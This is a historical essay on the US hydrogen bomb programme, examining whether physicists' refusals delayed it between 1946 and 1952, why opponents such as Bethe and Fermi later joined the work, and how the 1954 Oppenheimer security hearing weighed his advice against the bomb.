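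The journalists James Shepley and Clay Blair publicised the charge in their 1954 book *The Hydrogen Bomb*. They argued that opposition to the bomb had caused some of the programme's unnecessary delays, and that the United States had nearly lost its lead in atomic weapons. Both worked in the Washington bureau of Time and Life, and Time defended them in *The H-Bomb Delay*. Rabi called the book a "sophomoric science-fiction tale". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that his laboratory had pursued fusion with "the maximum appropriate emphasis".

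*Time* had a good answer to Bradbury, that the whole quarrel had been about what emphasis was appropriate. Oppenheimer's side had called a greater effort undesirable, not impossible. But this does not show that a greater effort would have produced a bomb sooner.

The main witnesses all had something to defend: Teller his judgement, Bradbury his laboratory, and Bethe his friend Oppenheimer. Fitzpatrick (1999) dismisses the delay as a myth in *Igniting the Light Elements*. Fitzpatrick had access to secret papers that most historians cannot see, but was also a Los Alamos employee.

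### 1946–1949: few people and no workable idea

Bethe wrote his reply to Shepley and Blair in 1954, "in some anger", and the government kept it secret until about 1980. The fuller version, *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, lists four things that a hydrogen bomb required: a workable idea, enough competent people, highly efficient fission bombs and fast computers. The idea came in 1951, and the first suitable computers arrived that year. The laboratory could not adapt its fission bombs well enough to ignite a hydrogen bomb until 1950 or 1951. Bethe concluded that there "simply are no 'three lost years' from 1946 to 1949".

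Bethe's strongest point is about fission bombs. Every hydrogen bomb design needed one to start the fusion reaction, and the wartime models were crude. Bradbury made the same argument in a press statement that Los Alamos Science (1983) reprinted. He said that if the laboratory had dropped fission for fusion in 1946, the country would have had far fewer atomic bombs, and the scientists would have lacked the techniques that a hydrogen bomb required. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because much of the supporting detail was secret.

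Computers were less essential than Bethe suggested. Fitzpatrick points out that the Soviets designed their layered bomb with teams of people doing the arithmetic by hand. The calculation that first exposed the weakness of the classical Super, early in 1950, was also done by hand, so in principle someone could have done it years earlier.

But Los Alamos had few people to do it. The table gives the size of its theoretical division, which was responsible for the basic design of weapons. The figures up to 1949 come from Fitzpatrick's *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, and the later ones from Bradbury and Bethe.

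| When | Theorists | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 35 | The laboratory finishes the wartime bombs |
| 1946 | 8 | Most of the staff go home |
| 1947 | 12 | Preparations for new fission tests |
| 1948 | 14 | The fission tests take place |
| End of 1949 | 22 | The Super debate |
| End of 1950 | 35 | The classical Super is in serious trouble |
| 1954 | Over 50 | The United States tests bombs that aircraft can carry |

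Bethe estimated from the division's monthly reports that it spent about half its time on fission and half on fusion from 1946 to 1949. This corrected his testimony at the Oppenheimer hearing that only a small fraction of its scientists worked on fusion. Even so, half the time of a dozen people was not much, and the fission tests of 1948 took up all the laboratory's punched-card calculating machines.

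The shortage of people may also have delayed the hydrogen bomb indirectly. One of the laboratory's fission designers recalled that the laboratory had to put off the 1948 tests by a year because it lacked staff. If better fission bombs had to come first, as Bethe insisted, that delay could have held up the hydrogen bomb too.

Most of the missing scientists had left weapons work altogether to teach, finish their degrees or return to open research. They had not refused to work on a hydrogen bomb. The town was also too short of housing to take many replacements, which in February 1948 made Bradbury reluctant to hire more people even to run the fission calculations.

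Teller's complaint about a lack of moral support has some basis. At a meeting in February 1947, Oppenheimer summarised the General Advisory Committee's view that Los Alamos would perhaps do better not to press ahead with the Super, and that a bold reactor programme might attract new people instead. But Teller had also left Los Alamos. In 1946 he said he would stay only if the laboratory either tackled the Super on a large scale or carried out twelve fission tests a year, a number it could not manage until 1951. In 1947 he suggested putting off work on the hydrogen bomb for two years until better computers were available.

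Bethe thought that extra theorists in these years would have worked on the classical Super, and might at best have shown by late 1949 that it would probably fail. He saw no reason to think this would have produced the successful idea sooner. Yet he also believed that Teller's despair over the failure had stimulated that idea. If so, discovering the failure earlier might have led to the idea earlier. Even then, Bethe argued, a smaller and less experienced laboratory would have taken longer to turn the idea into a bomb, and he was probably right.

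A larger effort might also have produced a layered bomb like the Soviet one. Teller's 1940s version was far too big for any aircraft, and in September 1947 he wrote a very pessimistic report on it. More theorists might have found a smaller version, as Sakharov did in 1948. They would still have needed the lithium fuel, and the AEC did not order work on a plant to make it until 1951.

The shortage of theorists therefore probably delayed the programme somewhat between 1946 and 1949, mainly in checking the classical Super. Nobody has shown that the delay was as long as four years, and conscientious refusal was at most a small part of the cause.

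### 1950: a shortage of senior physicists

After Truman's announcement, Los Alamos had a presidential order and many more jobs to fill. The people already there were not deliberately slowing the work. From March 1950 the laboratory's staff worked a six-day week for almost three years. When Bethe visited around 1 April and tried to defend the General Advisory Committee's advice, he met "almost universal hostility".

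Recruiting from outside went badly. Teller toured universities that winter and spring, and told the Joint Committee's staff that he was shocked at how cold younger physicists were towards the atomic programme. Their reasons included secrecy and loyalty checks as well as the morality of the bomb. Teller telegraphed Frederic de Hoffmann, a former colleague in Paris, that he had little hope of getting any "prominent names", and begged him to come back, which de Hoffmann did.

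In August Teller and Wheeler made the complaint in an official progress report, *Status of Thermonuclear Development* (1950). They wrote that theorists had studied the hardest questions "within the severe limits set by insufficient manpower", and that it was still impossible to say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or made economic sense. About half a dozen theorists were designing devices for a test in 1951. In an appendix, Teller and Wheeler called the shortage of "the right men" the main obstacle to faster analysis.

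Teller and Wheeler also claimed that the number of theoretical physicists at Los Alamos had fallen. Shepley and Blair later wrote in their book that it fell during 1950, but they were wrong about the year as a whole, when Bradbury's count rose from 22 to 35. Teller and Wheeler's claim may be partly compatible with that count, since they may have made it before the summer, when many of the new recruits were due.

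The new recruits were mostly young people with recent doctorates, but Teller wanted experienced physicists. He thought a dozen good ones could be worth as much as the rest of the 400 people the laboratory planned to hire. Bradbury answered that he would gladly have "a Bethe or two", but that such people did not "come by the dozen".

Meanwhile the classical Super was failing. For it to work, an atomic bomb and an affordable amount of tritium had to start the deuterium burning, and the burning then had to spread through the rest of the fuel. On his own initiative, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked the first step by hand with a colleague, Cornelius Everett. They found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong and that the bomb would need an extraordinarily large amount of tritium. A later calculation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, convinced almost everyone except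 Teller and Wheeler that there was no practical way to ignite the Super.

That summer Ulam and Fermi found that the burning would probably not spread either. Their calculation was too simplified to be final, but Bethe's 1952 *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* stated that the year's work had shown "every important point" of the 1946 programme to be wrong. By the autumn Teller was proposing one complicated scheme after another to save the design. Most of the laboratory was still preparing the 1951 test, which would show that a small amount of tritium and deuterium could burn, but the test would not make the classical Super work.

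Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that more people could not have produced any more progress between January 1950 and early 1951. This is too strong, because a few people working by hand had made the year's most important discovery, so a few more good theorists might have made it earlier. An earlier discovery would have saved effort on a bad design, but it would have brought a working bomb closer only if it had also led someone to a better idea.

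The refusals may also have slowed the programme by taking up Teller's time. He spent much of 1950 travelling to find recruits when he could have been working on the design. Since he later supplied half of the design that worked, this could have mattered more than any of the vacancies. But he was still trying to make the classical Super work, so there is no way to know whether more time would have led him to the successful design sooner.

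### 1951–1952: the new idea and a second laboratory

Early in 1951 Ulam was studying fission weapons when he thought of compressing the fusion fuel strongly before it burned. He and Teller described the first half of what became the Teller–Ulam concept in a paper of 9 March. Within a month Teller had added the second half, and de Hoffmann had made the preliminary checks. Bethe, who had followed the subject for nine years, found the concept about as surprising as the discovery of fission.

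After that, the programme met very little resistance. The General Advisory Committee backed the concept in June 1951 and, according to Bethe, allocated more money than Los Alamos had requested. Teller later recalled having to fight for permission to speak at that meeting and then changing the committee's mind in twenty minutes, but nobody else who was there remembered it that way. The laboratory finished the theoretical design of the Mike device by June 1952 and exploded it on schedule on 1 November, about twenty months after the March paper.

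Teller himself was the most notable person to refuse work in this period. In September 1951 colleagues urged him to direct the theoretical work on Mike. He wanted an earlier test, disliked some of the people he would have worked with, and left. Others solved the remaining design problems, which Bethe describes as major.

Teller had been pressing for a second weapons laboratory, and in December 1951 he told the General Advisory Committee that Los Alamos had become too rigid. Oppenheimer agreed, on the committee's behalf, that some lines of fusion work needed more serious thought. Teller then took his case to the Air Force. David Griggs, an Air Force official, said the service saw "almost literally criminal negligence" in the five-year delay in starting a large effort. The Air Force threatened to set up its own laboratory if the AEC did not, and the AEC yielded. The new laboratory opened at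 Livermore, California, in 1952 under Herbert York and had about seventy scientists by the end of the year.

Livermore was founded to speed up a programme that was by then largely no longer slow. It came too late to affect Mike, and Los Alamos had already planned most of the 1954 tests. Shepley and Blair said that competition from Livermore spurred Los Alamos on. Bethe conceded that Livermore might have slightly influenced one additional device and a few small experiments, but Los Alamos had developed every hydrogen weapon that had worked by 1954. He added that answering Teller's campaign took up leading scientists' time just when they were having difficulty with the design of Mike. There is no good evidence that refusals delayed any of the work in 1951 and 1952.

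### When only a few people can do the work

Many physicists refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, but in 1950 their refusals made little difference, mainly because the design was bad and no number of willing physicists could have made it work. The bomb's later arrival therefore does not establish the replacement claim, which is that someone else will do the refuser's work. It also gives no reason to think that refusals would make little difference in a programme with a sound design and too few experts to carry it out.

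The claim that someone else would do the work held fairly well for most jobs at Los Alamos. Bradbury could not get the famous physicists, so he hired young ones, and the universities were training many more. The laboratory could even replace Teller once it had the Teller–Ulam concept.

The argument that someone else would have done the work is much less convincing for the few people who found the error in the 1946 figures and then the idea for a working bomb. If Ulam had left Los Alamos in 1949, someone else might eventually have checked the figures, but nobody had been assigned to do it. Bethe thought the idea was a stroke of genius that no one could have planned. Soviet physicists reached it too, in 1954, so it did not depend on one or two irreplaceable people. But that was three years later, and by then they knew the Americans had exploded very powerful bombs. Without Teller or Ulam, the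 United States might well have waited years for the idea.

Nobody could have predicted whose refusal would matter that much. Recruiters in 1950 were pursuing eminent scientists, but Ulam was already on the staff and found his part of the answer while working on something else. A physicist deciding whether to join could reasonably expect to make little difference, but could not be sure.

Teller's charge against Oppenheimer also undermines the claim that scientists who refused could be replaced. He said Oppenheimer could have changed the outcome without doing any of the work, just by encouraging others to stay. Teller probably exaggerated the effect, but a laboratory that can find someone else to do a leading scientist's calculations may still be unable to replace that scientist's influence on whether others join.

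## Why did physicists who opposed the bomb help to build it?

Bethe and other opponents still disliked the hydrogen bomb when they joined the work. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and in 1951 the Teller–Ulam concept convinced Bethe that the Soviet Union could build the bomb too. He later said that somebody else would have done his work if he had refused, and that he had hoped to promote disarmament from inside. His career gives both ideas only limited support.

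### Bethe's refusal

Bethe had not opposed the Super before the autumn of 1949, and Galison and Bernstein note that he took out a patent on it that year. In October Teller asked him to return to Los Alamos full-time.

Teller and Bethe remembered Bethe's answer differently. In a recording for Web of Stories, Teller recalled Bethe saying "Yes, I will come", and then taking a telephone call from Oppenheimer, who invited them both to visit. Bethe wrote in 1954 that he had felt "the greatest misgivings" from the start. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he placed the visit to Oppenheimer in Princeton, whereas Teller placed it in Washington. Oppenheimer told them about Conant's letter against the bomb but did not make his own view clear. Teller left convinced that Bethe would now refuse. Bethe did refuse, but he insisted that he had decided independently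 of Oppenheimer, whom Teller's allies later accused of turning physicists against the project.

On 14 February 1950, two weeks after Truman's announcement, Bethe wrote to Norris Bradbury that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He said he would take no further part in discussions of it, though he might reconsider if war broke out. In April he made his case publicly in Scientific American, in a passage reprinted in Garwin and von Hippel's *In Memoriam*. He agreed that it would be better to lose our lives than our liberty, but he thought a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy both.

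### Why he went to Los Alamos

Bethe started work on the bomb that summer. In his 1954 essay he said he had cooperated once the government made its decision, which he considered too large for scientists to make themselves. But deference to an elected president cannot be the main explanation, because he sent his refusal to Bradbury after Truman had decided.

The Korean War fits the dates much better. Bethe had said that only war might change his mind, and the Korean War began about four months later. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1993)*, he confirmed that it influenced him. Nobody could have built a hydrogen bomb in time to affect the fighting in Korea, so he was presumably worried about a wider war.

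Bethe also hoped to prove that hydrogen bombs were impossible. Such a proof would have applied to the Russians as well, and he thought it would have made both sides safer than they could be once the bomb existed. This was a good reason for an opponent to join, because it did not require trusting Stalin. Teller seems to have suspected something similar. In 1952 he told the FBI that Oppenheimer had sent Bethe to Los Alamos to find out whether the bomb was feasible.

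This plan could backfire, because showing that one design fails does not rule out every other design and may help someone find a better one. If Bethe was right that the failure of the classical Super drove Teller to the successful idea, people who hoped for a negative result may have helped to produce a working design.

By the spring of 1951 Bethe could no longer hope that the bomb was impossible. He said in 1993 that he changed his mind mainly because the new concept was so good that the Russians could probably use it too, and he thought it better for America to build the bomb first. He had not changed his moral judgement of the bomb, which he said was "just as bad after it was feasible".

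Bethe was confident that Soviet physicists would make the discovery, which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody could have planned it. The historian Martin Sherwin raised this difficulty in the 1982 interview, pointing out that German physicists had started on the atomic bomb well before the Americans and had failed to build one. Bethe's best answer was that the idea was almost certain to succeed once somebody had it. It was therefore risky to assume that the Soviets would not find it, and they did in 1954.

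Bethe wrote in his essay that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it". But a few pages earlier he had said that America's position would "not be untenable" even if the Russians had the hydrogen bomb and America did not. He apparently saw losing as a serious disadvantage rather than a catastrophe, so the race gave him a weaker reason to help than it gave Teller.

### Fermi, Rabi and the physicists who stayed away

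Teller said in the same recording that he had approached Fermi before Bethe. By his account, Fermi hoped the bomb would not work, thought the Soviets would be happier too if it did not, and told him, "I will not work on it." Teller was speaking long afterwards, and nobody else seems to have heard the conversation. His account also fits a little awkwardly with Lilienthal's notes of the October meeting, in which Fermi at first argued that the country had to develop the weapon. But Fermi could have believed that and still not wanted to work on it himself.

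Fermi worked on the hydrogen bomb with Ulam at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, on calculations that made the classical Super look less likely to work. That autumn Teller told the General Advisory Committee that better data might improve the bomb's prospects, and Fermi replied that the data would probably confirm the bad news. Like Bethe, he hoped the work would show that the bomb could not be built.

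Fermi's reasons are harder to establish than Bethe's. The United States never proposed the joint pledge he and Rabi had wanted, so Fermi could not say that the Soviets had refused it. Rabi, who wrote the annex with Fermi, also helped with the bomb later by advising Project Matterhorn, the hydrogen bomb group that John Wheeler set up at Princeton in 1951.

Some physicists stayed away, although their reasons are not always clear. In March 1950 Bradbury described Richard Feynman, a young theorist who had worked at wartime Los Alamos, as "pretty definitely 'no'". A year later Wheeler, who had taught Feynman, asked him to come to Princeton. Wheeler put the chance of war by September at 40 per cent or more and told Feynman he would make a bigger difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Feynman, who was planning a year in Brazil, declined. He may have had moral objections, or he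 may simply have preferred Brazil. Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come "as things stand now", though Bradbury thought encouragement from Conant might change his mind.

Victor Weisskopf signed the physicists' protest of February 1950 and encouraged Bethe's public campaign. Bradbury complained that the lack of enthusiasm shown by Weisskopf, Bethe and Oppenheimer was influencing others. Galison and Bernstein do not name Weisskopf among the opponents who later joined. Bethe's letter to Bradbury is the clearest moral refusal they quote, but Bethe abandoned that refusal within months.

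### What the committee's change of mind shows

Oppenheimer invited the AEC commissioners, his own committee and the leading weapons scientists to a meeting in Princeton on 16–18 June 1951. Bethe said he gave the main presentation of the new concept because Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would receive it better from him. The committee quickly backed the concept.

Bethe's essay quotes testimony from the 1954 hearing that the committee "would never have opposed the development" if it had had this proposal in 1949. Oppenheimer's own statement was a little more cautious. He said he could not easily imagine that the tone of the 1949 report would have been the same. He also said that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded.

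If these statements are right, the committee's moral objection was much weaker than it had sounded. The Teller–Ulam concept made the bomb practical to build with comparatively few resources. As recently as November 1950, Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the AEC, had warned Congress that one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs. The new concept removed most of that objection, but it did not answer the charge that the Super was a weapon of genocide, and such a weapon is worse if it is more reliable and takes fewer resources to build.

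Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony is open to doubt. He was defending himself against the accusation that he had obstructed the programme, so it helped him to present his opposition as a technical judgement that new facts had overturned. In 1952 he had served on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, even though he knew by then that the design was promising, which suggests that he still had other objections. Conant had not been won over either. When he left the committee that June, he wrote in his diary of "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

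Fermi, Seaborg and Hartley Rowe had also left the committee in 1950, so Rowe, one of the strongest moral objectors, had no vote in 1951.

In 1949 the AEC had asked the committee whether the country should make an all-out effort to build the bomb. The question had also changed by June 1951. The president had ordered the work, American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and the committee had to advise on which design to fund. A member could still think the bomb was a mistake and prefer the design that worked. Losing their technical doubts made it easier for members to cooperate, but those doubts had been only part of the 1949 objection, and probably never the main part.

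### "Somebody else would"

Garwin and von Hippel quote Bethe as later explaining, "If I didn't work on the bomb, somebody else would". Bethe's description of his own work supports this replacement claim. He said in 1993 that he had done "very little". He joked that his main contribution was to tell the engineers that an inch is 2.54 centimetres, not 2.5. He also calculated how radiation would penetrate the bomb's outer casing and showed that one of Teller's late objections to the design was mistaken, but he thought his work "was not critical to success".

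Hans Bethe was probably being modest about his contribution. Garwin and Gottfried report in *Hans in War and Peace* (2005) that he headed a theoretical group working on the bomb and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953. Even so, the laboratory had other good theorists by then and could probably have managed without his calculations.

Bethe's reputation would have been harder to replace. In March 1950 Lewis Strauss planned to show him parts of Klaus Fuchs's confession, expecting this to "straighten Bethe out" and to have "a salutary effect on the others". Teller wanted Bethe to present the new concept for much the same reason. Plenty of people could explain the physics, but few of them had publicly opposed the bomb, so a well-known critic who joined the project also lent it his reputation.

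Ulam never had moral doubts about the work, and he thought it conceited to assume that a project "can't be done at all" without you. He was right that no one person's absence could have prevented the bomb forever, but his own part in the design made him a poor example of this.

### Influence from inside

Bethe also thought that if he stayed around Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament". An early chance came in 1952, when Oppenheimer's panel tried to stop the first test. Bethe's position inside the programme might have mattered most then, but it did nothing for disarmament. He was helping to solve the design problems of the Mike device that year. He said in the 1982 interview that he had heard about the proposal from Oppenheimer and seen a document on it just before or just after the test, but had not realized how good the idea was.

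Bethe had more influence after 1957, when he became one of the first members of President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee. He suggested that the government study whether it could verify a ban on nuclear tests, and he chaired the panel that did the study and produced the first design for a verification system. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of 180 seismic stations, which they thought could detect underground explosions above five kilotons. Opponents of a ban kept Bethe from being a full delegate, but he was an influential adviser.

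Teller and his colleagues then found that a country could cheat on a test ban by setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. Bethe was sceptical, but after doing his own analysis he concluded that they were right in principle. The United States demanded more inspections than the Soviets would accept, and the 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. It ended American and Soviet testing in the atmosphere, but Garwin and Gottfried judge that it "did little to slow the nuclear arms race".

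Bethe had more success opposing missile defence. He had studied it for years on a secret government panel, and in 1968 he and Richard Garwin explained in Scientific American how an attacker could defeat the proposed American system with decoys. Their article helped to turn Congress against it, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences. To make his case, Bethe needed both his inside knowledge and his freedom to speak in public. On the same panel he had also opposed MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets, but the United States went ahead with them. He admitted that the panel's paper on MIRVs was not "terribly strong", because its members were concentrating on missile defence. In 1982 Bethe said that missile defence was the only important weapon the country had not built.

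His influence from inside was therefore real but limited, and he may not have had to work on the hydrogen bomb to get it. He had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, and the General Advisory Committee had asked for his technical opinion in October 1949, when he already opposed the Super. But a few years away from secret work would have left him less able to judge new weapons. His two explanations also depend on each other. If he was easy to replace at Los Alamos and hard to replace as an adviser, he gave up little and gained something. His decision looks worse if he contributed as much to the bomb as his admirers say.

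In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from developing and making nuclear weapons. He wrote that individual scientists could still influence events "by withholding their skills". In 1951 he had believed almost the opposite, but now the Cold War was over, and he was asking everyone to stop, so that nobody would be left to replace a scientist who refused. He never quite settled whether he had been right to join. He said his reasons had seemed "quite logical", but he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

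## What did the 1954 hearing decide about Oppenheimer's advice?

In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4–1 to deny Oppenheimer access to secret information. Officially, the majority based its decision on his character and his association with Communists, not on his advice against the hydrogen bomb. But the three-man board that heard the evidence had counted his attitude to the bomb against him. Many scientists concluded that the government might punish an adviser whose advice later became unpopular. It is much harder to show that this fear changed what scientists told the government.

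### How the case arose

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the General Advisory Committee and was only an occasional consultant, but he still had powerful enemies. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an account of the case, he had annoyed the Air Force by contributing to two studies, one favouring small battlefield weapons over complete reliance on large hydrogen bombs and the other calling for better air defences. Strauss also had a personal grievance. In front of a congressional committee in 1949, Oppenheimer had brushed aside his worries about exporting radioactive isotopes. When President Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the AEC in June 1953, Strauss told him he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme.

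On 7 November William Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had worked for Senator McMahon and run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 1952 he had arranged for a nearly hundred-page history of the hydrogen bomb programme that named Oppenheimer as a main cause of delay.

Borden had no new evidence. An AEC security official called his letter "a rehash of old stuff". The FBI thought he had distorted many of the facts, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. But the administration feared what Senator Joseph McCarthy would do if he learned that it had ignored the accusation. On 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

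Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges on 23 December. Most concerned the years from 1938 to 1943, when Oppenheimer had given money to the Communist Party and had many Communist friends and relatives. In the last paragraph, Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had reportedly opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. Nichols also wrote that the opposition Oppenheimer led had "definitely slowed down" the bomb's development.

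In part of this paragraph, Nichols accused Oppenheimer of misconduct, such as working against a policy after Truman had settled it. In another part, he only described the advice that the AEC had asked Oppenheimer for in 1949. Listing that advice beside Oppenheimer's Communist friendships invited the suspicion that the friendships explained the advice. Eisenhower did not accept the claim about delay. On 7 April 1954, after McCarthy had blamed Communists in government for holding up the bomb for eighteen months, Eisenhower told reporters that there had been no delay.

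Strauss hoped Oppenheimer would resign quietly. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve. His lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, proposed that the AEC restore Oppenheimer's clearance and not consult him before it expired at the end of June, but Strauss and Nichols turned this down.

### The testimony on the bomb

The hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May, and forty witnesses testified. Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, chaired the board, whose other members were the businessman Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. The AEC published a censored transcript that June. The full text, in nineteen volumes, appeared sixty years later on the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* page. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes scholars who concluded that the restored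 passages contain nothing damning and tend "to exonerate him".

The hearing was unfair in ways Oppenheimer's side could only partly see. Strauss, who would later vote on the outcome, chose the board's members. He also had them spend a week reading the files with Roger Robb, the trial lawyer he had hired to present the case, while Oppenheimer's lawyer, Garrison, had to stay away. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports of them to Strauss and Robb. Garrison had at first decided not to apply for a security clearance. When he changed his mind in late March, Nichols said there was too little time, although Robb's clearance had taken eight days.

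Under Robb's questioning, Oppenheimer first said that he had opposed only a crash programme in 1949, then conceded that the majority annex, which he had signed, went further. Rabi gave some support to Oppenheimer's first answer. He recalled Oppenheimer saying during the 1949 meeting that he would sign either annex or both, and took this to mean that Oppenheimer was "not unalterably opposed". But the majority annex was unconditional, so the board had reason to doubt that Oppenheimer had objected only to haste.

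Seaborg's letter did Oppenheimer more harm. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not known Seaborg's view, because Seaborg was in Sweden and "there was no communication with him". Time reported that later that day Robb produced the letter, in which Seaborg had said he could not conclude that America should hold back. Robb asked whether the earlier testimony had been true, and Oppenheimer answered, "No, that was not true."

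Henry Smyth, the only AEC commissioner who later voted for Oppenheimer, thought there was probably an innocent explanation. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) found it hard to see how Oppenheimer could have forgotten the letter, but harder to see why anyone would suppress a letter and then hand it to the AEC in his own files. Seaborg had also raised no objection when the committee went over its October advice in December 1949. Smyth's explanation of the motive is persuasive, but Oppenheimer had still given the board a false account of an important point.

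Teller was the most damaging scientific witness. He said he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal but had often found his actions "confused and complicated". He would therefore like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray asked him directly about clearance, Teller replied that, on the basis of Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it. That standard would let the government bar any adviser whose recommendations it came to regret, even one who kept secrets well.

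Decades later, Teller recalled that he had meant to recommend clearing Oppenheimer until Robb showed him part of Oppenheimer's secret testimony just before Teller testified. If so, Robb had prepared a supposedly independent witness with evidence the witness should not have seen.

Rabi told the board that the case was unnecessary because Oppenheimer was a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy ...". He also asked what more the government wanted from the man who had given it the atomic bomb, "mermaids?" Conant said that if opposing the hydrogen bomb made someone a security risk, he was one too, because he had opposed it as strongly as anybody. He was then serving as Eisenhower's High Commissioner in Germany, so his opposition had not disqualified him from high office.

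Bethe denied that Oppenheimer had organized the public criticism of 1950. He said that after Truman's decision, Oppenheimer would not discuss policy with him at all, because the president had told the committee not to talk about its reasons. Bethe also did not see unwelcome advice as a sign of doubtful loyalty. He thought a person who offered deeper insight, even in unpopular suggestions, was showing "particular loyalty".

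### The board's 2–1 recommendation

On 27 May the board recommended, by two votes to one, that the AEC not restore Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members agreed that he was loyal and had been unusually good at keeping secrets. They also found that 20 of the 24 charges that did not concern the bomb were true or substantially true.

Time's *A Matter of Character* reports the reasons Gray and Morgan gave for their recommendation. They concluded that Oppenheimer had shown "a serious disregard for the requirements of the security system" and was dangerously open to influence. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing as to raise a doubt" about employing him on defence work if he kept the same attitudes. They did not believe he had been "entirely candid" in saying that he had opposed only a crash programme.

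The board largely cleared Oppenheimer of resisting Truman's policy. It found that after January 1950 he had neither opposed the bomb openly nor declined to cooperate. But it found that if he had "enthusiastically supported" the programme, the work would have proceeded much more vigorously, and success might have come sooner. The board could not determine whether opposition had slowed the bomb's development, though it concluded that opposition had delayed the start of a concerted effort.

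Gray and Morgan in effect faulted Oppenheimer for not campaigning for a policy he had advised against, which was a strange thing to hold against an adviser. Nobody had required him to be enthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb, and it would have been surprising if he had been. It would have been fair to criticise him if he had promised help and then withheld it, but the board found that he had not. Like Teller, Gray and Morgan also assumed that one man's attitude could change the pace of a national programme.

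Gray and Morgan also worried that Oppenheimer had gone beyond the role of a scientific adviser. Time quotes them as saying that he had used his influence where his convictions did not necessarily reflect technical judgement or serve "the strongest offensive military interests of the country". The first objection resembles Teller's view that scientists should leave policy to elected leaders. It was a poor criticism of the 1949 advice, because the AEC had itself asked whether America would use a Super if it had one. The second is more troubling, because a scientist who recommended air defence over more bombers would fail that test however sound the reasoning.

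Evans dissented. He wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb" and that nothing in the testimony showed otherwise. The AEC already had most of the damaging information when it cleared him in 1947, and Evans thought that denying him clearance would be a black mark against the country.

### The commission's different grounds

Garrison immediately protested that the board had punished Oppenheimer for his opinions. When Nichols sent the case to the commissioners on 12 June, he too recommended against clearance, but said he was not relying on those opinions. The commissioners decided the case on 29 June, and most of them also said they were not relying on his opinions.

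| Who decided | Clear him? | How the bomb counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, for the board | No | His conduct raised a doubt about future service |
| Evans, for the board | Yes | Not against him |
| Nichols, general manager | No | Only as evidence of whether he told the truth |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, commissioners | No | Officially not at all, but they cited his testimony about Seaborg |
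| Murray, commissioner | No | Not at all |
| Smyth, commissioner | Yes | The evidence did not support the charges |

The Atomic Energy Commission's main opinion (1954) found "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and said that his associations with Communists had gone far beyond what was prudent. In its most serious example, from the war, his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report it, gave an army security officer a false account, and for some time would not name Chevalier. He was still seeing Chevalier in December 1953.

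The Chevalier incident was the strongest part of the case against Oppenheimer. Even Smyth called it "inexcusable". A commissioner could reasonably think that someone who lied to investigators about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence should not have access to war plans, whatever he thought of the hydrogen bomb. Zuckert (1954), who signed the main opinion, wrote separately that no single factor, including this incident, had decided the matter for him and that he had considered the evidence as a whole.

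The commission's majority also wrote that neither the commission nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This was wrong about the board, whose majority had distinguished his conduct from his opinions but was disturbed by conduct that consisted largely of opposing the bomb and then failing to support it warmly. The commission's own six examples of bad character included what he had said about Seaborg's letter. That example concerned his truthfulness, but the commission would never have asked him about the letter if its charges had not included his advice on the bomb.

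Thomas Murray's opinion was the oddest, because he wrote the commission's most careful defence of dissent yet was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal (Murray, 1954). He argued that a scientist with moral doubts has a right to voice them, and that the government may command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. "Lack of enthusiasm," he wrote, "is not a justiciable matter." But he defined loyalty, for people in secret work, as exact obedience to the security rules, and held that Oppenheimer had broken them through his associations, "however innocent in fact".

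Smyth thought the only question for the commission was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Investigators had followed him, opened his mail and listened to his telephone for much of eleven years, and had found no sign that he had ever revealed any. Smyth thought most of the other incidents were lapses of memory or ordinary meetings with former students and relatives.

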